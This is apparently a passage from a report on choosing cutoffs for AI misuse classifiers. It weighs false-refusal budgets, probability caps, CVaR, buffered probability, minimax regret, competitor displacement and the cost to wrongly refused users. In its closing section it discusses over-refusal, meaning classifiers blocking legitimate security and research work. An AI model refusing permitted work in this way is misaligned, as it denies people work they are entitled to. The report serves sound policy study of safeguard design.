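| False-refusal budget of 0.1% | Fewest misses within the budget | False-refusal rate | 3.09 | None |
| Probability cap of 1 in a million a year | Fewest false refusals within the cap | Miss rate, attack frequency | 0.89 | 0.984 |
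| Buffered probability at $2.8 million | Smallest share of worst outcomes that average $2.8 million | As for expected cost, plus a loss level | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Minimax | Smallest worst-case loss | The possible losses | Blocks everything | 1 |
| Minimax regret | Smallest worst-case gap from the best cutoff | As for expected cost, plus a range of error | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| CVaR | Lowest average over the worst 1% | As for expected cost, plus α | 0.80 | 0.99 |

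### The price hidden in a false-refusal budget

A platform with a false-refusal budget uses the lowest cutoff that keeps F(τ) within that budget. This is the Neyman–Pearson approach, which limits one kind of error and then makes the other as rare as possible. *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) sets out the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which says that the best test for a given limit chooses one hypothesis when the evidence is sufficiently more likely under it than under the other. In the worked example, the ratio of these two likelihoods rises with the score, so no rule with the same budget catches more attacks than a simple cutoff.

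The approach is popular because a platform can measure its false-refusal rate on its own traffic without estimating the cost of a catastrophe. According to *Imbalanced classification* (2020), a cost-based rule needs a cost for each error and gives no explicit control over either error rate.

But every budget implies such an estimate. A budget of 0.1 per cent puts the cutoff at 3.09, where the classifier misses 2.8 per cent of attacks. This cutoff minimises expected cost only if attacks would cost about $0.5 million a year with no classifier, whereas in the worked example they would cost $500 million. Doubling the budget to 0.2 per cent would add $10,000 in false-refusal costs and prevent about $5.6 million of expected harm.

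| Budget | Cutoff | Misses | Yearly loss without a classifier that would justify the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 3.29 | 4.4% | $0.2 million |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 2.8% | $0.5 million |
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.4% | $24 million |
| 4.3% | 1.72 | 0.05% | $500 million |
| 21% | 0.80 | 0.0013% | $50 billion |

No confidence level makes CVaR agree with the 0.1 per cent budget here, because CVaR can only add weight to the rare loss. In statistics the limit is usually set by habit, and *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) describes the usual 5 per cent as a "longstanding convention". The 0.1 per cent budget is also a round number and may have no better basis.

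Published budgets are also hard to interpret because companies measure them on general traffic. Suppose that 1 per cent of requests concern biology and that all of a biology classifier's false refusals fall among them. An overall rate of 0.1 per cent is then 10 per cent within biology. If the two bell curves describe biology requests and everything else scores far lower, the cutoff is 1.28 instead of 3.09. The classifier then misses only 0.01 per cent of attacks, and the implied yearly loss is $44 million instead of $0.5 million. An outsider who sees only the overall rate can't tell whether the platform misses many attacks or wrongly refuses many biology requests.

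Sampling error can also make a classifier exceed its false-positive budget. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) warns that a classifier that meets its limit on a sample may have a much higher true error rate. To be 95 per cent sure of flagging no more than 0.1 per cent of benign exchanges, a platform that sets its cutoff on a sample of 10,000 can flag at most four of them instead of ten. With a million exchanges, the allowance is about 950 instead of 1,000, so the problem is minor for a platform with plenty of benign traffic.

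If the budget leaves too many misses, the platform can limit both error rates and send doubtful cases, those scoring between two cutoffs, for review. Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, give a way to choose the cutoffs. They tested it on data about criminal reoffending, with a limit of 25 per cent. The usual method kept one error rate below the limit but left the other well above it. Leaving some cases undecided typically brought both below it. In the worked example, limits of 0.1 per cent on false refusals and 0.05 per cent on misses would require reviewing everything that scores between about 1.70 and 3.10, including 4.3 per cent of benign exchanges. These limits cover only the exchanges that the classifier decides itself, so any attacks that reviewers missed would add to the total.

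### A cap on the chance of a catastrophe

Safety regulators often limit the probability of an accident directly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects examples. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

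If a platform used the two nuclear figures to cap its yearly chance of a catastrophe, the looser cap would give a cutoff of 2.12, with 1.7 per cent of benign requests refused, and the stricter one would give 0.89, with 19 per cent refused. CVaR can't match the looser cap at any α, because that cap allows more risk than the expected-cost rule does. CVaR can match a cap only if the cap is at or below 1 in 39,000, the chance of a catastrophe under the expected-cost cutoff.

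Many regulators use a pair of limits like this and require risks between them to be "as low as reasonably practicable". A company must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This rule has the same structure as CVaR. If "grossly disproportionate" means spending more than ten times the expected harm prevented, the platform should multiply D by ten. That gives a cutoff of 1.26 and matches CVaR at α = 0.9. A disproportion factor is easier to explain to the public than a confidence level, and it doesn't change abruptly when the probability of a catastrophe rises above 1 − α.

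Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the limits they cite range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. In the worked example, these two limits would mean refusing 19 per cent and about 90 per cent of benign requests respectively, so a platform could find a precedent for almost any cutoff. AI companies' frameworks offer no common standard either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that they differ in their risk tiers, thresholds, and the buffers they leave between evaluations and thresholds.

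A cap needs no estimate of costs, but it depends on the attack frequency and the miss rate, which a platform knows poorly. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that, until estimates improve, risk limits should inform decisions but not determine them. They also warn that a limit gives companies a reason to produce low risk estimates.

### Buffered probability of exceedance

A probability cap also ignores the size of the loss. Chaudhuri, Kramer and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization*, give the example of a structure that fails when the load exceeds its strength. A cap on the chance of failure treats a load just above that strength the same as one far above it.

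Buffered probability of exceedance corrects this. Choose a loss level x, then find the share of worst outcomes whose average is exactly x. CVaR starts from the share and finds the average, so the two measures are inverses. Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev (2018), in *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions*, give a formula much like the Rockafellar–Uryasev one:

buffered probability = min over ν < x of { E[(L − ν)+] / (x − ν) }.

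In the annual loss model, setting CVaR equal to x and solving for 1 − α gives

buffered probability = λm(τ)D / (x − NcF(τ)),

provided x lies between the expected loss and the largest possible loss.

The measure works well as a limit. A platform that counts only harm from misses might allow at most a 1 per cent chance of losing over $100 million. In the worked example, capping the ordinary probability at 1 per cent allows a cutoff of 4.16, which misses a fifth of attacks. Capping the buffered probability instead gives a cutoff of 2.12, which misses 0.2 per cent, because each catastrophe is 100 times the $100 million limit and so counts 100 times. Chaudhuri and colleagues show that a buffered cap is equivalent to a limit on CVaR, here $100 million at α = 0.99, so the choice between them is a matter of presentation. *Multi-period Mean-Buffered Probability of Exceedance in Defined Contribution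 Portfolio Optimization* (2025) applies the buffered version to retirement savings, where the saver specifies a disastrous level of wealth instead of a confidence level.

Minimising buffered probability can give very different results from minimising CVaR. At a loss level of $2.8 million, both give a cutoff of 0.80. At $5 million, which sounds more tolerant, the buffered-probability cutoff falls to 0.20 and the platform refuses 42 per cent of benign requests. At any level above $10 million, the rule has the platform block everything, because refusing every request costs only $10 million and makes a larger loss impossible. Keeping costs below the chosen level earns no credit under this rule, so the platform uses all the room below that level to refuse more requests.

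Buffered probability has one advantage over CVaR, in that it still reflects improvements when catastrophes are common. At α = 0.99, CVaR stays at $10 billion whether the classifier never acts or has a cutoff of 5. At a loss level of $1 billion, the buffered probability is 50 per cent if the classifier never acts, 25 per cent at a cutoff of 5, and 7.9 per cent at a cutoff of 4.

The buffer also grows as the tail gets heavier. By the formula Norton and colleagues derive for power-law losses, the buffered probability is 4 times the ordinary one when the tail index is 2, and 14 times when it is 1.1. When the index is 1 or below, the average loss is infinite and the buffered probability equals 1 for every loss level, so it is no more useful than CVaR.

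### Minimax and regret

A minimax rule picks the cutoff with the smallest worst-case loss, without using probabilities. As Chaudhuri and colleagues note, this is CVaR with α equal to 1. In the worked example, the worst case at any ordinary cutoff is a catastrophe costing $10 billion. Blocking everything costs a certain $10 million, so minimax blocks everything. If the platform had more than 10 billion benign requests a year, blocking them all would cost more than the catastrophe. Minimax would then switch the classifier off, since a catastrophe remains possible at every cutoff in between.

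Minimax regret is more moderate. A cutoff's regret is how much more the platform loses with it than with the cutoff it would have chosen had it known the true risk, and the rule picks the cutoff whose maximum regret is smallest. Suppose the estimated chance of a catastrophe is either right or 100 times too low, and the platform won't say which is more likely. Regret can then reach about $23 million a year at a cutoff of 1.72 and $1.4 million at 0.80. The rule picks 1.07, where regret is about $0.76 million in either case and the platform refuses 14 per cent of benign requests.

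CVaR gives the same cutoff at α = 0.96. If a platform believes its estimate could be up to 100 times too low but has no idea how likely that is, α = 0.96 is better supported than α = 0.99, which amounts to assuming that the estimate is certainly 100 times too low.

### Confidence levels in banking and insurance

Financial regulators use both VaR and CVaR. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, uses expected shortfall at 97.5 per cent to set the capital that banks must hold against trading losses. It previously used VaR at 99 per cent, which gives almost the same figure when losses are normally distributed. Solvency II, the European Union's rulebook for insurers, uses VaR at 99.5 per cent over one year.

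Neither level suits a misuse classifier well. The Basel level would multiply the loss from a catastrophe by 40 and give a cutoff of 0.98, at which the classifier would refuse 16 per cent of benign requests. The Basel level is a convention tied to the older VaR rule and has no connection with catastrophic misuse. The Solvency II measure is worse, because VaR at 99.5 per cent leaves out any catastrophe with a yearly chance below 1 in 200. A platform that minimised this measure would raise its cutoff to 3.72 and miss a tenth of attacks.

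The rules also have a different purpose, which is to determine how much capital a firm needs to survive its own losses. Holding more capital lets a bank absorb a bad year, but it wouldn't let a platform undo an epidemic.

### The company's tail and the public's

Bankruptcy limits what a company can lose. If the platform in the worked example has $1 billion in assets, a $10 billion catastrophe costs its owners $1 billion and other people bear the rest. If the company counted only its own loss, it would choose an expected-cost cutoff of 2.18. The chance of a catastrophe would then be 1 in 8,400 a year, compared with 1 in 39,000 at the cutoff that minimises the public's expected loss.

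Applying CVaR to the company's own losses doesn't reliably close this gap. At α = 0.9, it happens to give 1.72, the cutoff a risk-neutral public would choose. But if the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the company's cutoff stays the same while the public's falls to 0.80. The multiplier needed to correct for limited liability depends on how far the damage exceeds the company's assets, not on α.

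Insurance premiums have the same weakness. In the contract that Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki propose, the premium covers expected payouts and includes a charge for the insurer's tail risk. The contract limits total payouts, so the insurer pays the same for a catastrophe that just reaches the limit as for one a thousand times as large, and the premium doesn't reflect damage beyond the limit. The contract also requires the cutoff with the lowest CVaR, but this protects the public only if the CVaR calculation includes the public's losses.

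Companies don't bear all the losses from false refusals either, because users lose time that never appears in the company's accounts. If a company bore the same share of both kinds of loss, say a tenth, the two distortions would cancel and its cutoff would be right. But it probably bears a larger share of the losses from false refusals, because refused customers can complain or leave straight away, while the victims of a catastrophe may never have been customers.

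### A hundred platforms

The public's risk also depends on how many platforms there are. If a hundred independent platforms each have a 0.5 per cent yearly chance of a catastrophe, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39 per cent.

Each platform could correctly report meeting a 99.5 per cent standard. To keep the combined chance below 1 per cent, each would have to keep its own chance below about 0.01 per cent. For a platform like the one in the worked example, that means lowering the cutoff from 3.72 to 2.12, which raises false refusals from 0.01 to 1.7 per cent.

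The risks are unlikely to be independent, because a jailbreak that works on one model may work on many. That would make bad years rarer but much worse. Expected losses would still add up to half a catastrophe a year across the hundred platforms. A platform that minimises the public's expected loss can therefore set its cutoff without knowing how its risks relate to those of other platforms, as long as its attackers would not go elsewhere. A platform that minimises the public's CVaR would need to know this, because whether the public's tail is saturated depends on the combined chance of a catastrophe.

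Regulators in other industries have dealt with this by setting a combined limit. According to Koessler and colleagues, the American rules for rocket launches used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast. In 2016 a single limit of 100 in a million replaced them. In aviation, the regulator rather than each company decides how often catastrophic accidents are acceptable, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. The same paper finds that AI companies' frameworks rarely explain how to add up even the company's own risks.

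### Attackers who go elsewhere

A block prevents no harm if the attacker gets the same help from another model. Let q be the share of blocked attackers who would succeed elsewhere. The loss the platform can prevent is then (1 − q)D, which replaces D in every rule that uses it. The expected-cost cutoff rises from 1.72 to 2.18 if q is 90 per cent, and to about 3.09 if q is 99.9 per cent. A budget of 0.1 per cent would be right in the second case.

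Several companies have adopted versions of this argument. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed it to relax safeguards if another developer released a similarly capable model without comparable safeguards, but only if doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI also promised to remain more protective than the other developer.

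Williams and colleagues doubt that q is often close to 1. For q to be close to 1, attackers would have to know that the other model can help them and be able to switch to it easily. They would also have to gain no extra advantage from having access to both models, which is unlikely because models have different strengths. A company has to judge a competitor's abilities and safeguards from outside, and it has a financial interest in concluding that the safeguards are weak.

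The argument can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose attackers switch freely between two equally capable platforms. If one blocks nothing, the other prevents no harm by blocking and may as well stop. If one misses only 0.05 per cent of attacks, nearly every block by the other prevents the full loss, so the other should keep its cutoff near 1.72. Either situation can persist. A platform that treats q as fixed overlooks its own influence on q.

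This is a collective action problem, and Anthropic gave a similar reason for rewriting its safety policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's main justification was that catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do. The reasoning has merit, but it supports common rules for all platforms at least as strongly as it supports a looser cutoff for one.

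A narrower version of the argument is easier to defend. Anthropic aims to let Fable 5 find software vulnerabilities that other widely available models can already find, and to block searches for vulnerabilities they can't. This applies q only to vulnerability searches, where Anthropic can test the other models, and doesn't change the cutoff for biology.

Even then, if each new model adds 10 per cent to the risk from existing models, every release looks minor, but after twenty releases the risk is 6.7 times as high. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that comparisons with earlier AI systems can gradually normalise intolerable risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes the alternative of a standard fixed at one point in time. A platform could use the marginal loss to set today's cutoff and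 also track total risk against its level in a fixed year.

The law may not accept displacement as a defence. Williams and colleagues compare it to the case of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two was enough to cause the disease. No single mine could have prevented the illness, yet some courts would hold all five liable. A company that recognised a risk, installed safeguards and later weakened them would also find it hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

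### Should a catastrophe count for more than its average?

If losses are lives, there is a strong case for risk neutrality, because deaths are no less bad when they are spread out than when they happen in one disaster. Suppose a strict cutoff slows medical research and leads to 50 deaths every year. A lenient one avoids those deaths but carries a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 of a disaster that kills 10,000 people. The lenient cutoff leads to 10 deaths a year on average, but its CVaR at α = 0.99 is 1,000 deaths, compared with 50 for the strict one. Minimising CVaR therefore means choosing the strict cutoff, even though 40 more people die under it in an average year.

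One reply is that 10,000 deaths at once do more damage than 10,000 separate deaths, because they can overwhelm hospitals or bring down a government. This may well be true, but then the expected death toll should include the further deaths that result. If the disaster would eventually kill 60,000 people, the lenient cutoff leads to an average of 60 deaths a year, and a risk-neutral planner would also choose the strict cutoff.

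A better reply is that choosing the lowest average saves the most lives when a society faces many separate risks, such as dam failures, air crashes and epidemics, because good and bad luck roughly balance out. But a large enough catastrophe would outweigh all the others, and could leave nobody alive to benefit from the average. This supports giving extra weight to losses that a society couldn't recover from, but not to every loss with a yearly chance below 1 per cent, as CVaR does at α = 0.99.

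CVaR also won't suit people who want large accidents to count disproportionately. When catastrophes are rarer than 1 − α, it multiplies a $1 billion loss and a $100 billion loss by the same factor. A Dutch nuclear rule that Koessler and colleagues cite comes closer to what they want. An accident that kills 10 people may have a yearly probability of at most 1 in 100,000, and one that kills 100 people at most 1 in 10 million. An accident ten times as large must be a hundred times as rare, so each death carries more weight when more people die together.

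If the costs can't be estimated, switching from expected cost to CVaR doesn't help, because CVaR needs every number that the expected-cost rule needs, plus α. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes cost-benefit analysis as poorly suited to safety-critical decisions with high uncertainty and harms that are hard to quantify. That objection is a better argument for using a probability cap or minimax regret, or for testing several cutoffs against a wide range of assumptions.

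### The people wrongly refused

In the worked example, moving from the expected-cost cutoff to the CVaR cutoff adds 1.7 million false refusals a year. The people refused have done nothing wrong, and they bear the burden of protecting everyone else. Many of them may be doing protective work themselves. For example, Fable 5's classifiers block penetration testing and bug bounty work, which are part of security professionals' daily work.

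The usual answer is that a refused user loses some time, while the victim of an attack may die. Approved professionals can also get looser safeguards, and others can use a weaker model. This is a good answer for most users, but verification helps only those who can prove who they are and what their work is for. A student or independent researcher may have no institution to vouch for them.

An average cost of $1 per false refusal can hide rare, very large losses, just as an average for misses can. Suppose one false refusal in a billion delays work, such as fixing a critical software flaw or developing a vaccine, that would have prevented a $10 billion disaster. This adds $10 to the average cost of a false refusal and raises the expected-cost cutoff from 1.72 to 2.20. The CVaR cutoff rises much more, from 0.80 to 2.18, because disasters caused by refusals now fall in the tail and get the same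 hundredfold multiplier as those caused by misses.

No one has good evidence for a figure like one in a billion, and displacement lowers it, because a refused researcher can turn to another model as easily as an attacker can. But a platform that applies a tail measure to misses while counting every false refusal as a $1 loss assumes that a false refusal never causes a catastrophe. Most of the gap between the two cutoffs in the worked example comes from that assumption.

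A platform that still chooses the lower cutoff owes something to the people it refuses, and could offer them quick appeals or credit for lost work. These would also make the company bear more of the losses its caution causes. Charging for blocked requests, as Anthropic does in some categories, has the opposite effect when the request was benign. The platform should also check whether refusals fall more heavily on some groups. Suh and Uryasev, in *Fair Classification with Tail-Distribution Constraints*, compare how often people in different groups score above a threshold and, using buffered probability, how far above it they score. In their test on reoffending data, both kinds of constraint greatly reduced the gap between groups with a modest loss of accuracy. A misuse platform could make the same comparison between biologists and other users, or between people who write in different languages.
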